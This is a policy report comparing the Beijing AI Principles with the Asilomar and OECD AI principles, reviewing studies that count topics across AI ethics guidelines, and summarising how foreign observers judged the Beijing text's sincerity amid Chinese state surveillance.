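# How the Beijing AI Principles were received abroad, and how they compare with the Asilomar and OECD principles

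## What the Beijing AI Principles say, compared with the Asilomar and OECD texts

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen non-binding principles for the research, use and governance of artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, released them in May 2019, when companies, governments and research groups in many countries were publishing similar lists. Most of the principles resemble those on other lists, but the last, "Long-term Planning", is unusual in encouraging research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, and of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

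Foreign readers have differed over how seriously to take the Beijing AI Principles. This section compares the wording of the Beijing principles with that of two other lists. AI researchers drew up the Asilomar AI Principles around a 2017 conference in California. Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

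### The Beijing text and its backers

BAAI opened in November 2018. Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a non-profit institute for long-term AI research, backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter of the principles, according to the release notes in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (for automation and for computing technology) and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day of the launch. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of that alliance, but the release notes list only the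 alliance, so these sources don't show that the companies endorsed the principles individually.

"Beijing" in the title refers to the city and the institute. China's cabinet, the State Council, neither wrote nor endorsed the principles, as TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) pointed out. According to the same article, the science ministry had very likely approved them for publication, which seems to be an inference from the ministry's support for BAAI. In June 2019, an expert committee under that ministry issued a separate, more official document containing eight Governance Principles.

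Sources give two release dates. Xinhua's report of 26 May and the release notes both put the launch on Saturday 25 May. TechNode gave 28 May, as did the German data-protection journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* when it reprinted the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) that October. The later date is probably when BAAI posted the text online; China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May but puts the launch on the 25th. The launch came three days after the OECD adopted its own principles, so Zeng's group is very unlikely to have written its list in reply to the adopted OECD text, although an OECD committee had approved a draft in March.

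Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development. Under these, AI should benefit humanity and the environment and conform to human values, developers should weigh the ethical and social risks of their products, and systems should become more robust, controllable, fair and explainable. The last of the seven calls for open platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies". Three principles on use cover competent operation, informed consent and training. The remaining five, on governance, cover employment, international cooperation, revising rules as the technology changes, more detailed guidelines, and long-term planning. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations. This is only one reader's check, but it gives some reason to trust a comparison based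 on the English.

The preamble says AI's healthy development should support "the construction of a community of common destiny", which the German journal's reprint renders as "a human community with a shared future". Both translate *renlei mingyun gongtongti*, a slogan that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has used for his foreign policy since 2013 and that presents all countries' interests as bound together. *Mingyun* means fate or destiny, but Chinese officials have come to prefer the softer "shared future" in English. Foreign analysts noticed the slogan quickly. Elsa Kania quoted the "common destiny" version on Twitter on 30 May 2019, in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. Chinese institutions use the slogan routinely, so its presence is weak evidence that diplomats helped draft the principles, though it does link them to the language the government uses with other countries.

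### Who stands behind the other two lists

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran the Asilomar process and described it in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Its staff collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the people due to attend the conference and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups reworked the principles again, in several cases leaving competing versions of the same one. A last survey of all attendees then measured support for each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

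The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is an open letter that anyone may sign. The institute counts 5,720 signatures, and signing creates no enforceable duty. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists a California resolution supporting the principles as enacted, but a resolution of that kind expresses a view without binding anyone.

The OECD text has more political weight. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the resulting draft in May. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding either, but an OECD recommendation counts as a political commitment, and adhering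 governments are expected to "do their best" to implement it. The OECD (2024) reported to its council that 46 governments had adhered by December 2023. These were the 38 members and eight others, which included Brazil, Egypt and Singapore but not China.

The OECD has changed its text twice since 2019. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. In May 2024 ministers made broader changes:

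- They added language on misinformation, on misuse (intentional or not) and on environmental sustainability.
- They expanded the heading of the second principle. It had read "Human-centred values and fairness" and now begins "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".
- They moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the one on accountability, and extended the list of risks to labor and intellectual property rights.
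- They called for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour".

### AGI and superintelligence

The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the current OECD Recommendation or in the 2019 wording of its principles, which survives almost unchanged in a version the G20 adopted. The governments came close to the subject when they remarked that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee", and closer with the 2024 provision on overriding and shutting down systems. The OECD had asked governments about the main risks from advanced AI models while preparing the 2024 revision, but the revised text has no clause on AGI.

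The Beijing AI Principles address AGI and superintelligence in their final principle. It says that continuous research "should be encouraged" into the dangers that AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence" might pose. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that assists human thinking, a much less alarming subject than the other two. The principle also asks for consideration of "strategic designs" that would keep AI "always" beneficial to society and the natural world. That aim allows no exceptions, but the obligation is slight. The principle does not say who should encourage or fund the research, or what should happen if it revealed a serious danger.

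Asilomar has a whole group of principles on "longer-term issues". Set beside the Beijing clause, they look like this:

| Subject | Asilomar | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of future AI | "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" | No provision |
| Extreme risks | Catastrophic or existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts" | Research on "potential risks" to be encouraged |
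| AI that improves or copies itself | "must be subject to strict safety and control measures" | No provision |
| Superintelligence | To be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | Research on its risks; "strategic designs" to be considered |
| AGI | Term not used | Research on its risks; "strategic designs" to be considered |

The Asilomar principles demand much more. They say that precautions "must" exist, in proportion to the expected impact of the risk, and they call for strict controls on one type of system, AI that could rapidly improve or replicate itself. They also say that superintelligence should be built only to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The Beijing AI Principles set no condition on building either AGI or superintelligence. Their general principle on controlling risks, which calls for continuous efforts to improve "controllability",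 would presumably cover such systems, but it applies equally to simple ones such as spam filters.

It was also easier for Asilomar's signers to be demanding, because they spoke for themselves and no institution had to carry out what they wrote. They disagreed about the principle on capability limits. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and agreed that scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions, but worried that the principle implied an immediate danger from superhuman AI. Weld thought this distracted from nearer problems such as job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville disagreed, arguing that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case by default.

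The Beijing list is the only one of the three that uses the term AGI. TechNode counted this in its favor in 2019 and found the list more substantial than the OECD's.

### Races, rights, jobs and implementation

The Asilomar and Beijing principles both address competition between developers. Asilomar focuses on safety, saying that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and a separate principle opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The Beijing principles call for cooperation across disciplines, organizations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race". They do not define "malicious", and the qualifier leaves room for a race that its participants consider benign. On weapons, they offer only a general statement that AI should not be used against people or to harm them. The OECD governments wrote at length about cooperation on standards and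 knowledge-sharing but did not warn against racing. If anything, they favored competition, hoping to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

The OECD text is the strongest of the three on rights. It refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its principles cover the rule of law, democratic values, privacy, non-discrimination and labor rights. It also says that people adversely affected by an AI system should get the information they need to challenge its output. The Asilomar principles do not mention democracy by name, but they say that people should have the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate", and that applying AI to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". The central sentence on rights in the Beijing AI Principles says that human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy,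 and rights should be sufficiently respected", but the text does not specify how much respect is sufficient or who decides. The preceding sentence says that AI research should serve "the overall interests of mankind", with no rule for cases where those interests conflict with an individual's rights. The Beijing text mentions neither democracy nor the rule of law.

The Beijing principle on informed consent is more concrete than Asilomar's right of control over data. It says that "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" should protect users' rights and interests when something unexpected happens, which suggests that a person could withdraw data or leave a service. Asilomar's right might well include this, but the Asilomar principles do not specify a mechanism.

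The Beijing AI Principles go furthest on employment. They call for "a cautious attitude" toward promoting AI applications "that may have huge impacts on human employment", and for exploring new kinds of work that use human strengths. Read plainly, this means the effect on jobs can be a reason to hold back on deployment. The other two texts do not include this idea. The OECD principles take the transformation of work as given and concentrate on easing it through training throughout working life, support for displaced workers, and consultation with employers and unions; OECD governments added a reference to social protection in 2024. These measures are more specific than anything in the Beijing principles, and a labor ministry could act on them. The Asilomar principles contain only a call for AI's economic prosperity to be "shared broadly" and a research question about how to automate while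 preserving people's "resources and purpose".

The Asilomar principles have no provision for implementation. One of the Beijing AI Principles' governance principles calls for "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields, and for active promotion of implementation through the whole life cycle of AI research, development and application. However, the Beijing text sets no deadline and gives no body responsibility for checking implementation.

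In 2019 the OECD's council told a committee to report within five years on how its AI Recommendation was being implemented, and in February 2020 the organization opened an online observatory of AI policy. By January 2024 the observatory's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adhering governments had a national AI strategy. These figures come from the OECD's assessment of its own Recommendation and rest largely on what governments chose to report. They show that governments have been writing AI policy, often with the OECD principles as a reference, but not whether AI systems in those countries became safer or fairer.

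### China and the G20 principles

China's government accepted much of the OECD wording through the G20 group of major economies. On 8 and 9 June 2019, two weeks after the launch in Beijing, G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan. AI was on the G20's agenda for the first time, and The Japan Times (2019) reported on the opening day that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD principles, which China and Russia had not signed. The ministers did agree, and the G20 (2019) ministerial statement, from a meeting that "gathered all G20 members", has an annex of G20 AI Principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation". At the Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June, the leaders welcomed the principles, again as non-binding, in the G20 (2019) declaration. The forum was familiar to Beijing. The ministers dated the G20's policy discussion of the digital economy to China's presidency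 in 2016, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) traces the group's cooperative approach to AI to the same year.

The annex repeats the OECD's 2019 principles nearly word for word, including the sentence that those working with AI "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". So in June 2019 the Chinese government joined a statement with stronger language on rights than anything in the Beijing AI Principles. It gave up little by doing so, because the G20 (2019) text "supports" the five general principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations on national policy, which in diplomatic usage means that governments have seen them but promise nothing. Neither the annex nor the OECD principles mention AGI or superintelligence.

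In 2021 the G20 leaders promised to advance the implementation of these principles. The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) gave China full marks on that pledge and gave Canada and Germany partial marks. The marks are for action on a single sentence of the leaders' declaration, so they don't measure how well each country protects the rights that the principles list.

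## What studies comparing AI ethics guidelines found

By 2019 there were too many lists of AI principles to compare clause by clause, so several research teams instead counted how many documents mentioned each topic or value. These studies contain less about the Beijing AI Principles than one might expect. One team published its analysis before the principles existed, and another, whose 2019 count is widely cited, stopped collecting documents a month before the launch.

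### Zeng's comparison of 27 lists

Zeng Yi compared other organizations' AI principles before leading the work on Beijing's. About five months before the Beijing launch, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) analyzed 27 lists of principles, including Asilomar's. Thirteen came from universities, non-profits and other non-governmental groups, ten from companies and four from government bodies. Only one list seems to have come from China, a set of "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" hosted on the website of the researchers' own institute.

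The researchers first extracted the text that stated each principle. Usually this was the title, with explanatory comments where the title alone was unclear. They chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI together with superintelligence (ASI). They picked keywords for each topic by hand. The keywords for fairness, for example, were "fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice". The AGI/ASI topic had only "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence".

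A fixed list of keywords misses variants, so the researchers widened it with word2vec, a method that turns each word into a long list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure how close two words are, the researchers took the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

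The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the words have little to do with each other. The researchers used vectors that Google had trained on news text to rank candidate words for each keyword by this score. They read down each ranking until they reached a word whose meaning had obviously drifted, then dropped that word and everything below it. For "fairness", this added "fair", "unfair" and similar forms. The researchers used their own judgment to set the cutoff and to add some extra phrases.

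A list's coverage is the share of the ten topics it mentions. A single use of one keyword counts as a mention, so a list that mentions seven topics scores 70%, however much it says about each.

One of the 27 lists covered all ten topics. The software company SAP ranked tenth by keywords but only joint 14th by topics, because its principles focused on collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety and seemed to leave out sharing, accountability and AGI. The Harmonious principles covered eight topics but gave little detail on any of them. Zeng and colleagues also compared types of author and found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while government bodies mentioned accountability significantly less than academic and non-profit groups did. The result for governments deserves little weight because it rests on four documents, two of them from the same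 Japanese ministry.

Most of the lists did not deal with AGI or superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues treated this as a gap to fill. One of their three suggestions for future principles was "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI". They argued that early planning would let people prepare for possible risks. The last Beijing principle, "Long-term Planning", uses nearly the same wording in its call for "strategic designs". The other two suggestions were more attention to safety in academia and industry, and principles that treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

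The project, known as LAIP, continued as an online platform. According to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), users can compare lists by keyword, topic or paragraph. By the end of October 2020 there were at least 76 lists, and Zeng reported in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* that none covered more than 70% of the "finer topics" then in use. Two years earlier, one list had covered every topic, but coverage percentages depend on which topics are counted. Adding documents can't lower the highest percentage, so if the original 27 lists were still in the database, the drop must come from dividing the topics more finely.

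### The count of 84 guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) identified principles by reading the guidelines rather than by using keywords. They found 84 documents by searching four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines, running Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and following up references. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to relevant passages, and 1,180 of those labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these 1,180 labels under eleven principles.

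No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in six. Jobin and colleagues saw "an emerging convergence" on the top five, but found that the documents differed substantially on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out.

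The sample includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which the table of documents lists under the Future of Life Institute's name, but not the OECD Recommendation or any document issued in China. The journal version, published in September 2019, has the same gaps. The search closed on 23 April 2019, about a month before the OECD adopted its principles and BAAI launched Beijing's, so it could not have found either text. Later citations tend to leave out what the sample contained.

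The review also contains no older Chinese documents, which the search's closing date doesn't explain. According to TechNode's timeline, Baidu's chief executive discussed the company's AI principles in May 2018, and the head of Tencent's research institute presented that company's thinking in December. However, Jobin and colleagues accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which ruled out anything available only in Chinese. The Beijing AI Principles have an English version, so they would probably have qualified if the search had run a few weeks longer.

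Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that their search might favor English and that new documents might have appeared after it closed. They listed Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia as under-represented, but not China. They still concluded that "the international community seems to converge" on several principles. Because none of the 84 documents was Chinese, the study does not show whether Chinese institutions share or reject this consensus.

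Even specialists have made this mistake. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) lists the OECD Recommendation as one of the 84 documents. Its notes to the same passage also list Baidu, Tencent and China among the main producers of guidelines, which may be true of the wider field but isn't true of this sample.

### Scoring the Beijing text on both schemes

Neither study scored the Beijing AI Principles, but both explain their categories well enough to code the principles roughly. The coding below is this report's own, based on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's full English text, and neither research team has checked it. The table shows the result under Jobin and colleagues' scheme.

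| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Matching words in the Beijing text |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | "transparency, explainability" |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | "fair", "discrimination and biases" |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | "safety", "harm" |
| Responsibility | 60 | "Be Responsible", "accountable" |
| Privacy | 47 | "privacy" |
| Beneficence | 41 | "benefit all mankind", "well-being" |
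| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | "freedom, autonomy" |
| Trust | 28 | "trustworthy" |
| Sustainability | 14 | "sustainable development" |
| Dignity | 13 | "dignity" |
| Solidarity | 6 | None |

The Beijing text appears to meet ten of the eleven, and the other, solidarity, is debatable. Jobin and colleagues used the labels solidarity, social security and cohesion for that category, and the Beijing text contains none of those words. But they found that solidarity mostly came up in connection with jobs, and sometimes with sharing AI's benefits or respecting vulnerable people. The Beijing principles cover employment, sharing benefits and people who might be "easily neglected", so a coder who read the category broadly could count all eleven.

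Three of the document's fifteen principles are enough to give it its score of ten. "Do Good" covers beneficence and sustainability. "For Humanity" covers privacy, dignity, freedom and non-maleficence, three of them in a single sentence. "Be Ethical" covers trust, fairness, transparency and (through the word "accountable") responsibility. The other twelve principles, which include the passages on employment, malicious races and AGI, do not raise the score.

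The Beijing text appears to cover all ten LAIP topics. For nine of them, it contains exact matches for the hand-picked keywords, including "cooperation", "share", "security" and "AGI". Accountability is less certain, because the text uses "accountable" and "responsible" but not "accountability" or "responsibility". This topic counts only under the widened keyword list, which presumably includes the adjectives, since the list for "fairness" includes "fair".

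A full score would have tied Beijing with the highest-scoring of the 27 lists from 2018. That would not be much of an achievement, since Zeng helped choose the topics before leading the drafting. The score also depends on how much text is included. Using only its fifteen titles and the hand-picked keywords, the Beijing list would match just four topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing and privacy. It would match privacy because "Informed-consent" contains the keyword "informed". It would miss the AGI topic because the title "Long-term Planning" contains none of that topic's keywords. Zeng and colleagues did add explanatory text where a title was unclear, however, and they would surely have done so for this one.

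The two schemes differ most in how they handle the clause on AGI. Jobin and colleagues have no category for AGI or superintelligence, although their sample included the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter, which is largely about AGI. This is a reasonable choice for a study of ethical values, since AGI is a technology. A coder might place the clause under non-maleficence, as a concern about harm, but several other passages in the Beijing text already fall under that heading. Deleting the clause would therefore leave the text's score at ten under Jobin and colleagues' scheme, but would lower its coverage under LAIP from 100% to 90%.

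### Shared words and shared meaning

LAIP records whether a document mentions AGI, but not what the document recommends doing about it. The Asilomar principles require planning against catastrophic risks and the Beijing principles call for more research, yet both documents get the same AGI/ASI mark. A company's principles would also get it if they mentioned superintelligence only to call it impossible. IBM's 2017 principles come fairly close to this, stating that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". They avoid the mark only because their wording doesn't include the keyword.

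Zeng and colleagues acknowledged problems of this kind. "Race" means competition between developers in the Asilomar principles, but in a list from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, it appears beside gender and sexual orientation as a possible ground of bias. The first use belongs under collaboration and the second under fairness. In the Asilomar principles, "self-improvement" is a risk in AI systems, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks it of researchers. Even the single topic of transparency can mean different things, since some writers want people to be able to check whether a decision was fair and others want engineers to be able to find out why a system failed. Zeng and colleagues also warned that low coverage of a topic may reflect a choice of emphasis and doesn't prove that an organization ignored it.

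Jobin and colleagues used human coders, who can easily distinguish the two meanings of "race", so their method avoids the crudest errors. But people can use a word in the same general sense and still want incompatible things. Some of the 84 documents would hold AI itself accountable in a human-like way, while others insist that only humans can be responsible. The documents that name a responsible party differ on whether it is the developer, the designer, an institution or the whole industry. Principles can also conflict in practice. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it can conflict with giving people control over their own data. Counting the documents that include each principle doesn't show which principle should take priority.

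The Beijing text's ten matches out of eleven show that its drafters were familiar with the international vocabulary. The matches are much weaker evidence that the drafters agreed with the OECD governments about, say, privacy, because the text's vague line on privacy gets the same mark as a detailed data protection regime would.

### Later surveys

Fjeld and colleagues (2020), a team based at Harvard, compared 36 documents from several regions, including East and South Asia. According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, every document addressed fairness and non-discrimination, 97% addressed privacy, 97% accountability and 94% transparency or explainability. The other common themes were safety and security, professional responsibility, human control of technology and the promotion of human values. None of the eight themes is specific to AGI. The summary mentions a 2018 Chinese white paper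 on AI standardization as part of the sample but does not mention the Beijing AI Principles, so it doesn't show whether these percentages include the Beijing text.

Guidelines that all discuss privacy can still disagree about it. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the white paper accepts that AI may gather more information about people than they have consented to share, and does not treat this as a breach of privacy. An Indian government discussion paper in the same sample argues for making the public much more aware of data collection so that people can consent effectively. This comparison relies on Corrêa and colleagues' summaries rather than the original documents, and the white paper is separate from the Beijing principles, which call for "sufficient informed-consent". Still, the two positions are too far apart for the 97% figure to be taken as a measure of agreement.

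Corrêa and colleagues also report a smaller review, in which the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff examined 21 documents chosen for their international relevance. He listed AGI safety and existential risk among the subjects that guidelines neglected. This supports the LAIP finding from 2018, although the two samples probably overlap.

The survey by Corrêa and colleagues is much larger, with 200 documents. They drew mainly on two collections, one of 167 documents from the research group AlgorithmWatch and one of 90 from LAIP, then added others from web searches and removed duplicates. They accepted documents in Chinese and five European languages. A team of ten read the texts and paraphrased how each one defined its principles, which is a better guide to meaning than a keyword. The Beijing AI Principles are probably among the 200, because they are Zeng's own list and Zeng runs LAIP. The description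 of the method doesn't mention them, though, and their inclusion wouldn't show how they compare with the average. The initial list of 17 principles had no heading for AGI or long-term risk, but the team later added headings when more than ten documents raised a subject that didn't fit.

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 documents from 25 countries, written between 2016 and mid-2019. The Beijing AI Principles were launched in that period, so the review could have included them, but the dates alone don't confirm that it did. The review found meaningful differences between documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organizations. The Beijing AI Principles would be hard to place in such a comparison because they had government, academic and industry backing.

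The strongest claim of agreement comes from Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*. Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the LAIP collection, which by then held more than 100 documents, including some from China, and found "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". The evidence is thin, because Younas identified ten shared themes through an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword categories and gives no count of how many documents contain each one. Zeng's team had built those categories to find topics that lists have in common, so a reader who starts from them is almost certain to find common topics. Younas also accepts that fairness may mean equity to one tradition, social harmony to another and divine justice to a third, and considers it enough that they recognize the same question, which is a much weaker kind of agreement than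 most readers would understand by "convergence".

One of the ten themes is "long-term responsibility". In 2018 the closest LAIP topic was AGI/ASI, which most lists had left out. Either the later documents changed a great deal or the broader label includes much milder statements about the future, but we can't tell which without counts. Younas associates the fear of AGI as an existential threat particularly with Western thought, and contrasts it with Confucian, Islamic and Indigenous ideas about living with powerful beings. The texts from May 2019 don't fit that contrast, because the Beijing AI Principles raised the risks of AGI and the OECD principles didn't.

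## How outside observers read the principles

Foreign commentators asked whether the Beijing AI Principles were meant sincerely and whether anyone in China would act on them, which counting shared words could not show. Their views fell into three rough camps. Some hoped that the principles signaled a change in how China would use AI. Some suspected a bid for standing abroad while surveillance continued at home. Others thought that the principles, sincere or not, shared the weakness of every other list of AI principles, which is that nobody enforces them. Several observers held more than one of these views, and TechNode expressed all three to some degree.

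### A possible opening

MIT Technology Review published the hopeful account that other writers repeated most on 31 May 2019, in an article that the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Media Coverage* lists as "Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?" The article's opening paragraphs, which EISMD reposted, suggested that the principles "might signal a willingness from Beijing to rethink how it uses the technology". They acknowledged that critics widely condemn China's government for monitoring citizens with AI, and that it would be easy to dismiss the talk of privacy as disingenuous, but they also described "a surprising willingness to discuss such issues within Chinese policy circles". This second claim is much weaker than the first, because a government can permit a discussion of privacy without changing anything it does.

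The hopeful view had less independent support than the number of articles suggests. CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note by lawyers at an international firm, borrowed the magazine's headline, quoted its opening and called the willingness to discuss such issues encouraging. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a news item from a German industrial trade fair, drew on the same article but was more doubtful. It said the wording was so general that people could interpret it quite differently, and that the Chinese government apparently saw no conflict between the guidelines and its planned social credit system, which rewards and punishes people for their behavior.

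Most of these writers treated the principles as evidence about the national government. A commenter on an AI safety forum, responding to a link to the Xinhua report, pointed out that "Beijing" here did not mean the national government. Hannover Messe overstated the official role by writing that the science ministry and the city had "commissioned" the code, when the available evidence shows only that they backed BAAI. But the principles were not wholly independent of the national government. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a German institute for China studies, describes a Chinese debate on AI ethics that has many participants but is overseen and kept within strict limits by the government. The principles are therefore decent evidence of what officials would tolerate in 2019, but they reveal little about what officials planned to do.

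The word "suddenly" in the headline reflected a common belief. The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* said that debate over AI ethics in China was "completely off limits" for scientists. This was wrong as a general statement. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, gave several counterexamples in the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). The government's 2017 AI plan had sections on ethics, some of which raised concerns about "human robot alienation". A 2018 white paper on AI standards, which Ding had translated, said that the design goals of AI should be consistent with the interests and morals of most humans.

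Some subjects were closed to public discussion, however. In KAS's later *Interview with Mr Jeffery Ding*, Ding said that people in China could not write openly about the use of AI against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The Beijing AI Principles were thus a smaller departure than the headline implied, and they did not address this subject, on which openness would have mattered most.

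TechNode's case for optimism rested more on the drafters than on the government. It thought they had a good track record and saw "every reason to believe they mean what they say". It also valued the decision to publish in English, because many Chinese researchers could follow foreign debates on AI ethics, but few foreigners knew what Baidu and Tencent had been saying, mostly in Chinese. TechNode argued that, as with carbon emissions, no norm on AI would be effective without China's agreement. Its comparison with the OECD is less convincing, because it dismissed the OECD list as ten single sentences when the full Recommendation is much more detailed.

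Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, wrote the most favorable account, in an essay for the British foundation Nesta. Gal described the principles as closely aligned with international ones but distinctive in their "applied approach", long-term outlook and use of Chinese philosophy. The evidence for the philosophical element is good. One governance principle refers to "optimizing symbiosis", which Zeng explained to mean harmony, the idea that forms of life evolve together instead of competing. Gal goes too far in calling the long-term outlook unique, because the Asilomar principles had covered long-term issues two years earlier. The "applied approach" is also doubtful, because TechNode rightly found that the document lacked concrete steps for implementation. MERICS repeats the point about applied goals but cites Gal's essay for it, so it adds no independent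 support.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, was struck by the principles' emphasis on cooperation at a time of rising tension between countries. In *Import AI 149*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Clark (2019) expected the principles to be "a prism via which the Chinese government will seek to regulate aspects of AI". He also noted that the United States had not yet published its own principles, although it had supported the OECD's.

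Readers looking for an opening today have better evidence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Chinese officials directly. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". Such statements may also be diplomacy, but they clearly come from the government, whereas in 2019 observers had to infer its views from the work of an institute.

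### Surveillance at home, standing abroad

The English version that TechNode welcomed also made some readers suspicious. greentfrapp thought it showed that the drafters were writing for an international audience, and that the brief, informal presentation and general language might mean they had not put much effort into the principles. In the report that China Daily carried, Zeng said openly that the principles showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". Almost everyone who publishes AI principles wants to be heard abroad, so writing for an international audience doesn't show whether a document is sincere or strategic.

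Packt Hub wondered whether China was signaling that it was ready to talk about ethics after the United States blacklisted the telecommunications company Huawei. The blacklisting probably didn't prompt the work, since it came only days before the launch, leaving very little time to draft fifteen principles and collect endorsements from two universities, two institutes and an industry alliance. It may have affected how the organizers presented the principles.

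China's use of AI at home is a more serious objection. TechNode believed that the drafters had acted in good faith, but found it "hard to take them seriously" because of the government's conduct. It cited a 2018 paper, with funding from China's National Natural Science Foundation, on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. TechNode argued that this served profiling rather than verifying identity, though the research might have had an innocent reason, since Chinese facial recognition companies had struggled with people outside the Han majority for lack of data. It also pointed to the state surveillance programs Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and to Alibaba, which brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai in May 2019 with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. Alibaba belonged to the alliance that endorsed the principles that same month.

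The artist and researcher Sherry Wong made a sharper version of this objection on Twitter, and Packt Hub reproduced it. Wong said that computer vision and automated decisions were already violating human rights in Xinjiang, then noted that the promise to respect privacy and dignity appeared only in the part on research and development. "So it's just for AGI?" Wong asked. Wong was right about where the promise appears. The part on the use of AI calls for informed consent but contains no general commitment to privacy or dignity, and the police use AI far more often than they develop it.

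MERICS concluded that "genuine concern for AI ethics" coexists in China with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. It argued that the Communist Party's leaders rank security and stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy and individual rights, and claim that only the party-state speaks for the collective. By that reasoning, using AI against Uighurs, whom the party presents as a terrorist threat, does not contradict an effort to protect the majority from harmful AI. MERICS also read the preamble's "community of common destiny" as part of a political project to keep the regime stable and advance its interests abroad. It advised European governments to work with Chinese counterparts but to treat official rhetoric on ethics "with great caution".

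Some of the report's evidence concerns Megvii, a facial recognition company that was one of BAAI's founding members. MERICS names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities. Megvii had an ethics committee to oversee its own AI principles, but one person it listed as a member said he had never joined.

The objection shows that the principles had no visible power over the most troubling uses of AI in China, including those by companies close to BAAI. Zeng's group may still have been sincere, since the surveillance programs belonged to the state and its suppliers, while researchers led the drafting. MERICS itself warned against treating all Chinese academic work on AI ethics as a tool of the state, and said many scholars genuinely wanted to make AI beneficial and maintain cooperation with the West.

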